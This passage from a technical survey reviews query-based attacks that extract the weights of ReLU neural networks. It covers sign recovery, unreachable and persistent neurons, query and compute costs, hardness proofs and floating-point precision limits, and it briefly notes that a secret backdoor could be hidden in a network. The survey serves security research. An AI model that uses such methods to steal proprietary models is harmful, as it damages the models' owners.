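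Liu and colleagues avoid the search by combining the wiggle with another method from Canales-Martínez and colleagues, which solves for a whole layer's signs at once. When the attacker takes a small step, each neuron in the layer contributes to the change in the output. Its contribution is the change in its sum multiplied by its influence on the output. The attacker can compute the changes in the sums from the signatures, so only the influences are unknown. An inactive neuron has zero influence, so solving the equations shows which neurons are active at that input, and therefore what their signs are. But this takes as many independent equations as the layer has neurons, and in deeper layers there are too few, for the same reason as before.

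The attacker can use the wiggle to make up for missing equations. Suppose a layer has eight neurons and the attacker has only five independent equations. They run the wiggle on every neuron, then look for an input where the signs they are confident about show that at least three neurons are inactive. They set the influences of those neurons to zero and solve for the rest, including the neurons whose signs the wiggle left uncertain. The attacker can also add equations from nearby regions of the input space, as long as only neurons in earlier layers have switched there, because the unknown influences are then the same in all of those regions.

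In layers 2 to 8 of the MNIST network, the wiggle alone found 44 of the 56 signs and the combined method found all 56. In layers 4, 5 and 8, the extra equations alone determined every sign. Both methods started with the correct weights of all preceding layers, which made the task easier than a real attack.

### Weights that no critical point exposes

An attacker can measure the weight between two neurons only at a critical point of the later neuron where the earlier one is active. Such a point may not exist, even if the weight affects the output at other inputs.

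For instance, suppose a network has one input x. Neuron A outputs max(0, x) and neuron B outputs max(0, x − 5). In the next layer, neuron C computes the sum A + 0.5B − 1. C switches only at x = 1, where B is inactive, so the attacker's measurements on C's boundary don't depend on the weight 0.5. But at x = 9, B outputs 4, so a copy without that weight would get C's sum wrong by 2.

Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. They distinguish them from "query-intensive" weights, which have a suitable critical point that the search hasn't found. When they doubled the number of critical points for their MNIST network from 3,000 to 6,000, attacking each layer separately, the number of missing query-intensive weights fell from 11 to 5, but the number of unreachable weights stayed at 8. Coverage, the share of the input space on which the copy had every weight it needed, rose only from 74.1%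 to 74.8%. In a network of width 16 that had no unreachable weights, the same doubling raised coverage from 71.4% to 79.5%.

"Unreachable" means unreachable by the present method. In the example, C's boundary gives no information about the weight, but the network's output still bends at x = 5, where B becomes active, and the size of that bend depends on the weight. A better attack might be able to use that information. No general remedy exists yet, and this is the only fault in the group for which Liu and colleagues offer none.

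### Eight layers from queries alone

With these improvements, Liu and colleagues attacked their two width-8 networks both end-to-end and one layer at a time with the true earlier weights supplied. The table's times and query counts cover only signature recovery, and its percentages count only weights that can affect the output.

| Network | Attack | Time | Queries | Weights recovered | Coverage |
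|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | each layer separately | 2 h 6 min | 209 million | 99.71% | 74.1% |
| MNIST | end-to-end | 1 h 43 min | 182 million | 99.68% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | each layer separately | 27 h 38 min | 884 million | 99.91% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | end-to-end | 19 h 18 min | 718 million | 99.90% | 73.5% |

In the end-to-end runs, recovering the signs took another 4 minutes and 114 million queries for the MNIST network, and 13 minutes and 215 million queries for the CIFAR-10 network. All of this ran on an ordinary desktop processor.

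Both end-to-end copies are missing parts that are needed for about a quarter of the inputs, even though the overall recovery rates are almost perfect. Those rates are high partly because the first layer, which the attack recovers in full, holds more than 90% of the MNIST network's weights and about 98% of the CIFAR-10 network's. In layers 5 to 8 of the MNIST network, the end-to-end attack recovered only 85% to 93% of the weights.

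The missing weights also vary greatly in importance. Most of the coverage lost in the CIFAR-10 network comes from a single weight in layer 4, which connects two neurons that are both active on 23% of inputs. The end-to-end attack therefore has much lower coverage than the 91.8% Liu and colleagues achieved by attacking the layers separately, even though its recovery rate is nearly identical. They expect that more queries would recover the layer 4 weight. In the MNIST network, a large part of the loss comes from an unreachable weight in layer 7, which more queries wouldn't recover.

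The copies are accurate on inputs where they have all the weights they need. The MNIST copy's relative error on those inputs is at most 0.00003, about a twelfth of the CIFAR-10 copy's. The coverage figures come from random points with coordinates between -1,000 and 1,000, far beyond the range of pixel values, so coverage on real images could be higher or lower.

The number of queries per layer rose only modestly with depth. For the MNIST network, the end-to-end attack used about 19 million queries to find the signatures in layer 2 and 33 million in layer 7. An earlier attack could not get past layer 4, so this result supports the view that much of the earlier barrier came from flaws in the method. But these networks are very narrow, and in an end-to-end attack on a network of width 16, small numerical errors stopped the attack at layer 7.

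### Is the hard-label attack really polynomial?

Carlini and colleagues claimed in 2025 that an attacker who sees only labels can extract a ReLU network in time polynomial in the number of neurons and the depth. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that this claim assumes the attacker can find dual points (critical points on the boundary between two labels) for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. That assumption is fair if each neuron is active on about half of all inputs, but in deep networks some neurons almost never switch between active and inactive.

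Neurons that are almost always active, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, make extraction harder. They continually affect the next layer, but the attacker can't find the boundaries that would reveal their weights. If a neuron becomes inactive on only one input in a billion, an attacker with a million random queries will probably never see it switch. Neurons that are almost always inactive matter less, because the attacker can leave them out of the copy with little harm to its accuracy.

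To find out how common such neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They fed random inputs to each network and looked for the neuron in each layer that was least often active and the one that was least often inactive. Both frequencies fell roughly exponentially with depth. They then collected a million dual points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. The counts were closely proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active. This value is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is inactive on one input in a million, so an attacker would have to search about 250,000 times longer to find the second neuron.

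The exponential trend was measured on particular networks with a particular kind of random input. Other deep networks may behave differently, and better-chosen inputs might find these boundaries sooner. Still, the trend undermines an unconditional claim of polynomial time. The 2025 algorithm may well run in polynomial time when its assumption holds, but the assumption seems to fail in at least some ordinary trained networks.

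The error from missing even one neuron out of 256 spreads to the next layer. An attacker who treats a persistent neuron as though its output were zero calculates the next layer's weights from incomplete values. A regression that leaves out a relevant variable has a similar problem. The coefficients of the other variables come out wrong if those variables are correlated with the missing one, and more data doesn't correct them.

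The mathematics is similar here. For a neuron in the next layer, the attacker takes small steps along the dual points' flat surfaces and records how the outputs of the current layer change. From these changes they build a matrix G̃, leaving out the persistent neuron, and take the direction in which G̃ is smallest as the signature. Let α be the average squared change in the persistent neuron's output, and let β be the list of average products of that change with the changes in the other neurons. Ito and colleagues prove that the correct matrix would have been

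G = G̃ − ββᵀ/α

The attacker can't compute the correction because they don't know α or β. They would still get the true signature if it happened to be perpendicular to β, but there is no reason to expect this in a trained network.

Ito and colleagues tested how missing a neuron affects the next layer by leaving one persistent neuron out of layer 9 and trying to recover layer 10. They measured the error as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the true and estimated signatures. The error fell as they used more dual points, then levelled off. As the network's width d rose from 16 to 256, the level it reached fell at a rate between 1/d and 1/d^1.5. Missing one neuron therefore causes less error in a wide network, but a wide network may have more persistent neurons to miss. In the MNIST networks they used for a later test, layer 4 had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons at widths of 64, 128 and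 256.

The same problem should affect attacks on raw outputs, since they also rely on finding a neuron's boundary. Liu and colleagues say always-active neurons need no special treatment because the final layer absorbs their effect. That seems right for neurons in the last hidden layer. But the output of a neuron in an earlier layer passes through further ReLUs, which the final layer can't undo, so Ito and colleagues' objection is more convincing there.

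Their alternative, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a ReLU has no effect on a persistent neuron, one that is always active. Suppose neurons a and b feed a persistent neuron p = 2a + 3b + 1. A neuron in the next layer computes 5r + 4p, where r is an ordinary neuron the attacker has already recovered. Substituting for p gives 5r + 8a + 12b + 4. The attacker knows the values of r, a and b, so they can recover the weights 5, 8 and 12, up to scale, from the later neuron's boundary. The ratio of 8 to 12 gives p's signature without requiring any critical points of p. The attacker then adds p to the copy as a plain sum with no ReLU, and the next layer's weights and bias account for p's sign and bias.

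When a layer has several persistent neurons, each later neuron reveals only a mixture of their weights. The attacker collects as many different mixtures as there are persistent neurons and uses those instead. This works because ReLUs have no effect on these neurons and so don't keep them separate, which means any equivalent set of mixtures can carry the same information forward. However, comparing dual points in pairs no longer reliably shows whether they belong to the same neuron. In the experiments, a reliable comparison needed three points at widths of 128 and 256, and four at a width of 64.

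Ito and colleagues tested this method on the networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in layer 4. They found the correct number in each, and the recovered mixtures matched the true weights to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The method avoids the exponential search by producing an inexact copy, which gives wrong answers on the rare inputs that make a "persistent" neuron inactive. The copy works on nearly all inputs, which would be good enough for most thieves.

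A year later, the same researchers built a complete attack around this idea in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). They also questioned how complete the 2025 extraction was. To find a neuron's sign, Carlini and colleagues start at a dual point and walk along the boundary between two labels, in both directions, until a neuron in a later layer switches. The shorter walk is usually on the active side, and they estimated that each neuron beyond the first layer needs about 1,000 such comparisons. According to Ito and colleagues, the experiments on trained networks ran this step with direct access to the network's internal values. If that includes the 935,370-parameter network, the largest hard-label result so far was not end-to-end. Carlini and colleagues have since added a demonstration that uses only queries, but on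 an artificial network whose weights didn't come from training.

The new attack finds signs without walking. It uses the two slightly different directions that the label boundary has on either side of a dual point. The neuron's own weights contribute to the boundary's direction only on the active side. The attacker compares the neuron's signature with both directions at many dual points. The similarity varies more from point to point on the active side, which identifies the sign. In deep layers, the attacker first has to correct for how the earlier layers stretch and squeeze the input space. Sign recovery usually needs no further queries, because it uses dual points that the attacker has already collected. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, Ito and colleagues found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 from 50 dual points per neuron.

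Four errors would normally be enough to ruin the following layers, so the complete attack also checks its signs against the boundary directions it has measured and corrects any signs that don't fit. It filters out false signatures, much as Liu and colleagues do, and uses cross-layer extraction to fill in missing weights. Using only labels, Ito and colleagues extracted networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The copies chose the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The six-layer networks had only 96 hidden neurons and were much shallower than the 20-layer networks in which the team had measured the exponential trend.

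## How does the cost grow with size, and is there a proven limit?

A wider network gives the attacker more neurons to find and larger systems of equations to solve, but it also produces fewer false matches between points from deeper layers. In a network of width 8, two critical points of a layer-7 neuron can be mistaken for layer-4 points only if 24 on-off states agree. At width 256, 768 states have to agree, which rarely happens by chance.

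Liu and colleagues tested this on layer 4 of a network with 784 inputs and sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons. They collected 100,000 critical points and merged those with matching signatures, which gave 189 groups of more than two points. Only three groups didn't belong to layer 4, and they contained three, three and four points. A minimum size of five would have removed all three and kept 177 of the 186 correct groups. In narrow networks, they needed several filters with hand-picked thresholds for this. But they didn't extract the wide network, and even layer 4 was incomplete, since 186 groups can account for at most 186 of its 256 neurons.

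### Why wide layers take so much computing

To find which critical points belong to the same neuron, the attacker compares their possible weights in pairs, solving a system of equations for each pair. Doubling the number of points roughly doubles the number of queries but quadruples the number of pairs.

The 100,000 points in the wide test form about 5 billion pairs. In the eight-layer networks of width 8, Liu and colleagues used 3,000 points per layer, which form about 4.5 million pairs. Each comparison also takes longer in the wide network, because it involves solving for up to 256 weights instead of 8. The standard method for solving linear equations takes time proportional to the cube of their number, so a system 32 times larger takes roughly 33,000 times as long.

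An attacker can reduce this work by discarding points from deeper layers before comparing the rest. When the attacker wrongly treats a deeper neuron as part of layer 4, each "weight" they compute is a sum over all the active paths between that neuron and layer 3. Liu and colleagues found that these sums tend to vary more than real layer-4 weights. Before filtering, only 11.8% of their 100,000 points came from layer 4. Discarding the signatures with the highest variance raised the share to as much as 26.5%, which should make the comparisons at least five times faster for the same number of useful points. They calculated this speedup instead of measuring it because the full procedure exceeded their hardware.

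This filter may work better on some networks than on others. According to the researchers' formula, if the weights average zero, each extra layer multiplies the variance by dσ²/2, where d is the width and σ² is the variance of the weights. A common way to initialise ReLU networks sets σ² to 2/d, which makes the multiplier 1. The difference the filter relies on would then have to come from training.

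As a rough estimate, suppose the attack needs a fixed number of critical points per neuron. The number of points then grows with the width w, the number of pairs to compare with w², and the time for each comparison with w³, so the total work grows with w⁵. Going from 256 neurons to 16,384, the width of the Llama model in the earlier comparison, would multiply the work for one layer by about a billion. Better algorithms could avoid many of these comparisons, but an attack that runs in polynomial time can still be impractical.

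Computing time already grows faster than the number of queries in small networks. Liu and colleagues attacked two MNIST networks, one with eight layers of 8 neurons and one with eight layers of 16, supplying the correct weights for the earlier layers each time. The wider network took 1.8 times as many queries and 5.4 times as long, although the attack used the same number of critical points for both.

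### Layers that narrow and layers that widen

The work an attack takes also depends on a layer's width relative to its input. In a contractive layer, which has fewer neurons than inputs, the attacker can usually change one neuron's sum while keeping the others fixed, which makes that neuron's sign easy to find.

An expansive layer has more neurons than inputs, so the neurons' weighted sums depend on each other. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three neurons, and a small step in the inputs changes the three sums by u, v and u + v. Any step that doesn't change the first two sums doesn't change the third either, so the attacker can't test the third neuron in isolation. The sign search of 2020 and the later neuron wiggle both avoided this problem.

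An expansive first layer makes the second layer harder to recover. The first layer's own signatures are no harder to recover, because the attacker still sets every input directly. If a network has 10 inputs and 40 first-layer neurons, of which 20 are active at some critical point, the attacker can get at most 10 independent equations there for 20 unknown second-layer weights. They then have to combine several points, using the slow comparisons described above. A contractive layer may be easy to recover itself, but it can cause the same problem later in the network if a wider layer follows it.

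Most of the networks in the end-to-end experiments narrow sharply at the first layer, from 784 or 3,072 inputs to a few dozen neurons or fewer, and then keep the same width or narrow again. A transformer's FFN first widens its input, by a factor of 3.25 in the Llama model. The attack by Ma and colleagues on expansive PReLU networks shows that extraction can succeed despite widening, but those networks were small.

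### How many queries does each weight take?

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues needed about 30 queries per weight for their largest network, but the figures for deeper layers are much higher. In the table below, the first three rows come from their attack and cover whole networks. The last three come from Liu and colleagues, who gave their attack the correct weights for the earlier layers, and cover only signature recovery.

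| What the attack recovered | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
| Layer 1 of 784-8×8-1 | 6,272 | 3.2 million | 500 |
| Layer 4 of 784-8×8-1 | 64 | 2^24.24 (19.8 million) | 310,000 |
| Layer 4 of 784-16×8-1 | 256 | 2^24.66 (26.5 million) | 104,000 |

The number of queries barely depends on how many weights the layer has, so the number of queries per weight fell by two thirds when the width doubled. Multiplying 310,000 by the number of weights in a frontier model would therefore be a mistake. Dividing the 19.8 million queries by the 3,000 critical points gives about 6,600 per point, or roughly eight for each of the 784 inputs. The second layer of the CIFAR-10 network, with 3,072 inputs, also took about eight queries per input at each point. For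 these layers, the number of queries is therefore about eight times the number of inputs times the number of critical points.

At that rate, 100,000 critical points in the 256-neuron network would take about 630 million queries, or about 9,600 for each of layer 4's 65,536 weights. This estimate assumes that finding the points adds relatively few queries, which stops being true in the deepest layers. Layer 8 of the width-16 network took almost five times as many queries as layer 4.

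Most of the 19.8 million queries went to points that contributed nothing to layer 4, because the attacker measures a point's signature before knowing which layer it belongs to. Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, identify the layer first by looking for critical points along three parallel lines in the same plane. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat throughout the input space, so it crosses the three lines at points that lie on a straight line. If the lines are evenly spaced and a boundary crosses the first at position 2 and the second at position 5, it should cross the third at 8. A deeper neuron's boundary has usually bent somewhere and would miss that position.

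For the second layer, Duan and Tang search inside a region where every first-layer neuron is active, so the first layer cannot bend a second-layer boundary. This requires the network to have more inputs than first-layer neurons. On the 784-8×8-1 network, they recovered signatures with 3.2% of the queries and 1.7% of the time of the best previous figures in layer 1, and with 0.1% of the queries and 3.7% of the time in layer 2. If the baseline for layer 2 is Liu and colleagues' 19 million queries, they used about 20,000. But these results cover only the first two layers of one very narrow network, and the layers that take the most work to extract are deeper.

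Attackers can also reduce the number of queries per critical point. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) measured the queries needed to compute a signature once the attacker has found the critical point, in *Beyond Scalar Probes*. The 2020 method took 6,268, again about eight per input, and theirs took 1,570. They used networks with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, some with random weights and some trained on MNIST.

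The attack's main idea is to use all of a network's outputs at once. Earlier attacks typically followed a single output number, even if the target returned ten. When one neuron switches, the slopes of all ten outputs change together, and each change is a multiple of the same list of weights. The attacker can combine these ten noisy copies into a better estimate without any additional queries. The fourfold saving comes from a simpler measurement, which queries one base point and 784 small steps on each side of the boundary, for a total of 1,570 queries. A version of the method that reads only the first output takes the same number.

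The extra outputs also reveal weights at the other end of the network, because when a neuron in the last hidden layer switches, the relative sizes of the ten changes give the weights from that neuron to the outputs. This suggests an attack that works inwards from both ends, which would halve the number of layers errors pass through. Abad and colleagues considered this and found that the attacker still can't generally determine the biases and signs this way, or reliably tell which layer a switch came from. They don't claim a stronger end-to-end attack.

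### A minimum from counting

No attack can get more information from an answer than the answer contains. A model with 10¹² weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If each answer contains 100,000 logits of 16 bits, it carries at most 1.6 million bits, so the attacker needs at least 10⁷ answers. If each answer is only one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, it carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, and the minimum rises to about 10¹² answers.

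The calculation assumes that all the bits in the weight file are unpredictable and that the attacker wants every one. An attacker who accepts weights rounded to 4 bits needs only a quarter as many answers by this count. On the other hand, the logits in one answer are far from independent, so they carry less information than their size in bits.

This is a limit on information and doesn't describe an attack. Nobody knows how to turn ten million answers into a trillion weights, and known attacks can need far more queries than the minimum. For the 784-128-1 network, with 64-bit weights and one 64-bit number per answer, the same calculation gives a minimum of 100,480 queries, and the 2020 attack used 30 times that. For the 64 weights in layer 4 of the eight-layer network, the minimum is 64 queries, and the attack used 19.8 million.

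### What theorists have proved

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that an efficient attack exists for every ReLU network with one hidden layer. Its algorithm produces a copy whose average squared error is below any chosen ε on inputs drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the input dimension, the number of neurons, the size of the parameters and 1/ε.

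The ability to choose inputs seems to be essential. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn all one-hidden-layer networks from random inputs when a little random noise is added to the answers. The two results are not perfectly comparable because of the noise, but they support the old hope that an attacker can avoid the hardness of fitting a fixed list of examples by choosing inputs.

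Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, go one layer further, to networks with two hidden layers (the third layer is the output). Their algorithm recovers many of these networks exactly, as long as the weights avoid certain unlucky coincidences. For example, it handles most networks whose first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the second hidden layer. The 80-40-20-1 network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020 doesn't meet that condition, so practical attacks can succeed where this guarantee doesn't apply.

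No efficient attack can copy certain deeper networks, if common cryptographic assumptions are right. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota et al., 2022) proves this for an attacker who can submit any real-valued input and read the full numerical output. The paper calls these "label queries", but they return raw outputs, not hard labels. The networks have a fixed number of layers and a size polynomial in the input dimension. The proof holds if either decisional Diffie-Hellman or Learning with Errors is true. Each is an assumption that a particular mathematical problem has no efficient solution, and each underlies widely used cryptographic systems.

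The hard networks compute pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random, so someone without the key can't efficiently predict new outputs even after seeing many others. If an efficient attack could make a reasonably accurate copy of any network of this depth, it could copy one that computes a pseudorandom function. The copy would then predict outputs for inputs the attack had never queried, which would break the function and contradict the cryptographic assumption.

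This argument has a gap, because pseudorandom functions take bits and a neural network also accepts numbers such as 0.3. Their security doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from such inputs. Chen and colleagues close the gap by adapting a construction by Daniely and Vardi. The network first converts every input number to a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so it uses a steep ramp, and an attacker could try querying points on the ramp. To prevent this, the network subtracts a penalty from the output whenever an input is close to zero.

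For instance, let the ramp run from −0.1 to 0.1. The penalty is 1 on the ramp and falls to 0 by the time the input reaches 0.2 or −0.2. Suppose the secret function f returns values between 0 and 1.

| First input | Second input | Bits | Penalty | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 1, 0 | 0 | f(1, 0) |
| 0.15 | −0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | max(0, f(1, 0) − 0.5) |
| 0.05 | −0.4 | on the ramp | 1 | 0 |

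An attacker who already knows f(1, 0) could calculate every output in the table. Querying the network on real-valued inputs therefore reveals nothing more than querying it on bits, and the security of the pseudorandom function carries over to the network.

The theorem doesn't establish exactly how many layers a network needs before it can be this hard to copy. A network with one hidden layer is always easy to copy for an attacker who can query it, while networks with some larger fixed number of layers can be hard. Chen and colleagues say that finding the smallest such number seems closely related to finding the shallowest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, a longstanding open problem in computer science.

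### Hiding a cipher inside a network

A secure cipher can become breakable when it is implemented as a neural network. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks that carry out block ciphers such as AES-128, the standard cipher with a 128-bit key, and hold the secret key in their parameters. It shows that an attacker can break the natural way of building these networks by sending inputs other than 0 and 1. The attack takes time proportional to the size of the problem, and it succeeded every time on full AES-128. Conference reviewers reproduced the results.

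A simple example shows why such inputs can be useful. The functions max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1) both return 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1. An attacker who can only input 0 or 1 can't tell them apart, but an input of 0.5 gives 0.5 from the first and 0 from the second. More generally, a cipher gets much of its strength because flipping one bit of its input, the smallest possible change, greatly alters what happens inside. Ito and colleagues point out that the analogy between ciphers and ReLU networks fails here, since a small enough change to a real-valued input usually doesn't switch any neuron on or off.

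Gerault and colleagues also repaired the weakness with a method that can build any cryptographic function into a standard ReLU network with provable security. The method adds a fixed number of layers, and the number of extra neurons grows only linearly, so someone could build the hard networks in the theorem at a reasonable size.

An owner could use this to make a network decrypt its inputs, check a user's authorisation, or contain a secret backdoor. That wouldn't necessarily protect the network's other weights. For example, if a backdoor responds only to one secret 128-bit code, an attacker will almost certainly never trigger it, but a copy without the backdoor would behave the same as the original on practically every other input.

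### Why hard cases say little about trained networks

The hardness theorem rules out an efficient attack that works on every deep ReLU network. The proof needs only one family of hard networks, designed around a secret key, so the theorem would still be true if an attack worked on every network anyone has ever trained.

Ordinary trained networks are probably different from the hard networks in the theorem. The theorem rules out even rough copies of the hard networks by any method, including distillation, yet distillation often works well on ordinary trained networks. Training is also an efficient way of learning from examples, so it couldn't have learned a pseudorandom function from them. If a trained network computes one, somebody probably built it in.

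However, the success of distillation doesn't show that the weights are easy to recover. Extraction could be hard for trained networks even though imitation is easy.

Evidence about more typical networks is limited. Carlini and colleagues cite a result that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper. This is closer to the ordinary case because it doesn't depend on a specially designed key. But the result applies to algorithms that use statistical averages over random examples, whereas an extraction attack chooses individual inputs and measures the outputs precisely.

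The polynomial-time claims for deep networks rest on conditions that some trained networks don't meet, so they don't guarantee that an attack on a trained network will succeed. For a trained network with dozens of wide layers, there is currently no proof that extraction is infeasible and no algorithm that is guaranteed to work.

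## How much numerical precision does extraction need?

Most of the extractions described so far relied on 64-bit answers, because coarser rounding can erase the small differences that the attacker measures. Moving the queries further apart makes the differences larger, but only until other neurons interfere.

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point formats, which are a binary version of scientific notation. Some bits hold the significant digits and others hold the exponent, which sets the scale. Rounding a number to the nearest value the format can hold causes a relative error of at most u, the unit roundoff. The 64-bit format has 53 significant bits, so u is 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, has only 8 significant bits, so u is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so the next value a logit can take after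 20 is 20.125.

### How far apart the queries must be

At a critical point of a ReLU neuron, the second difference f(x + hd) + f(x − hd) − 2f(x) equals c·h in exact arithmetic. Here c is a constant for the chosen direction d, and it includes the neuron's influence on the output. Rounding can change each output by up to u|f|, and the middle output counts twice, so the total error can reach 4u|f|. The signal is larger than this error only if

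h > 4u|f|/c

The step must also be shorter than the distance to the next boundary, or a second neuron will switch and spoil the measurement.

With c = |f| = 1, the minimum step is 2^-51 (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶) for 64-bit outputs and 2^-6 (about 0.016) for bfloat16. At that step size, the error can be as large as the signal. To measure the bend to within 1%, the attacker needs steps a hundred times longer, or about 1.6 in bfloat16.

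Wide networks leave little room for such steps. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a boundary along a segment of length 1, so the average gap between boundaries is 0.0001. With 64-bit outputs, an attacker could use a step of half that gap and measure the bend to about one part in 10¹¹. In bfloat16, even the minimum step would cross about 150 other boundaries on each side. Neurons with little influence on the output are even harder to measure, because if c is a thousand times smaller, the step must be a thousand times longer.

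This calculation includes only the rounding of the final output. If the target also rounds its inputs to bfloat16, an input of 1.001 becomes 1, so the attacker's small step is lost before the network computes anything.

Smooth activations have no boundaries to cross, but they bend everywhere, so a long step causes a different error. For a smooth function, the second difference is approximately h²f″ + h⁴f⁗/12, where f″ and f⁗ are the second and fourth derivatives along d. Dividing by h² gives an estimate of f″. Its rounding error is at most 4u|f|/h², which shrinks as the step grows, and its approximation error is about h²|f⁗|/12, which grows. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

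h = (48u|f|/|f⁗|)^(1/4)

The table compares four formats, with c, |f| and |f⁗| all equal to 1.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Minimum step at a ReLU boundary | Best step for a smooth function | Error in f″ at the best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00027 | 0.00000001 |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.041 | 0.0003 |
| float16 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
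| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

Going from 64-bit to bfloat16 makes the minimum ReLU step 35 trillion times longer, but the best step for a smooth function only about 2,400 times longer. The estimate of f″ gets much worse, but its error of 0.07 may still be tolerable if f″ is close to 1. In theory, low precision therefore gives a smooth network less protection than a ReLU network.

Hasan and Vassilev found a similar limit when they attacked smooth transformer FFNs. Their attack recovered the weights poorly with steps of 0.003 or less, and its results became stable at 0.01. A step of 0.01 is far larger than the best 64-bit step in the table and fairly close to the best 32-bit step. They used PyTorch, which computes in 32 bits by default, so rounding probably explains the limit.

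### How errors build up across layers

Small errors in the attacker's copy of the earlier layers end up in the equations for the next layer's weights, and solving those equations can magnify the errors. For example, the equations w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 2.01 have the solution (1, 1). If the attacker measures 2.02 instead of 2.01, an error of half a percent, the solution becomes (0, 2).

If each layer multiplied the error by ten, the attacker would lose one decimal digit of precision per layer. The 16 digits of 64-bit arithmetic would last about 16 layers, and the two or three digits of bfloat16 would last two or three layers. Real losses vary from layer to layer, but this simple model suggests the number of digits an attack needs grows in proportion to depth.

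Canales-Martínez and colleagues likewise expect the required number of bits to grow only polynomially with the size of the network, because their attack uses a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. That growth would be manageable if the attacker could choose the target's precision, but a 64-bit target returns only 16 digits, even if the attacker does their own calculations with a thousand.

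Extraction loses some of those digits at the start. In the 2020 attack on the 784-128-1 network, which had only one hidden layer, the largest error Carlini and colleagues found in any weight was 2^-29.4, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

The clearest evidence that errors build up across layers comes from Liu and colleagues' tests on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. When they gave the attack the correct weights for all the earlier layers, it recovered at least 93% of the effective weights (those that can affect the output) in each deeper layer, including layer 8. When the attack had to use its own recovered weights for the earlier layers instead, its results got steadily worse from layer 4.

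| Layer | Effective weights recovered end-to-end | Inputs for which the layer has every weight it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 6 | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| 7 | 76.4% | 28.1% |

In layer 7, the attack found only 12 of the 16 signatures, and those were too imprecise for sign recovery. It therefore stopped before layer 8. Both attacks used 3,000 critical points for each layer after the first, so a smaller search doesn't explain the difference.

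Liu and colleagues name floating-point imprecision as the main limit on their end-to-end attack. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of imprecision, because by layer 7 the copy was also missing about a tenth of the effective weights in layers 5 and 6. Those missing weights would have introduced errors into the equations even if every other weight had been exact.

### Getting more from the same digits

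Liu and colleagues reduced the errors in two ways. The first deals with the unknown scale factor in each recovered neuron. In layer 2 of their width-8 MNIST network, the nonzero factors ranged from 0.56 to 161.71. So when the attacker solves for a layer-3 neuron, some columns of the equations are hundreds of times larger than others, which makes the solution sensitive to small errors. To reduce this sensitivity, they rescale every column so that its entries lie between −1 and 1, solve the equations, and then undo the scaling.

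For one layer-3 neuron, the true ratio of the second weight to the first was 0.92. The attack estimated 0.95 without column scaling and 0.92 with it. Across the layer, scaling made the partial signatures about ten times more precise. It also raised the share of critical points the attack could match to a neuron from 88.9% to 96.2%, so the attacker would need to collect fewer points.

The second remedy improves a step that Carlini and colleagues introduced to refine a layer's weights after recovering them. Each critical point gives one equation, because the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is zero there. The attacker collects at least as many critical points as there are neurons in the previous layer and solves the equations together. This avoids some of the error in the original second differences, but it depends on knowing exactly where the critical points are.

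The attacker locates each critical point by finding where two fitted lines cross, so its position is uncertain when their slopes are close. An error of 0.001 in the height of one line moves the crossing by 0.001 if the slopes differ by 1, but by 0.1 if they differ by 0.01. Liu and colleagues therefore leave critical points where the slopes barely differ out of the refinement. They report that this made the recovered first layer of an MNIST network three times more precise, and they expect a greater benefit in wider networks.

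Foerster and colleagues advised against the refinement because it took 33 times as long as recovering the signatures. Liu and colleagues reuse critical points they have already collected, so the refinement takes a small fraction of the time in their attack.

### Targets that compute in low precision

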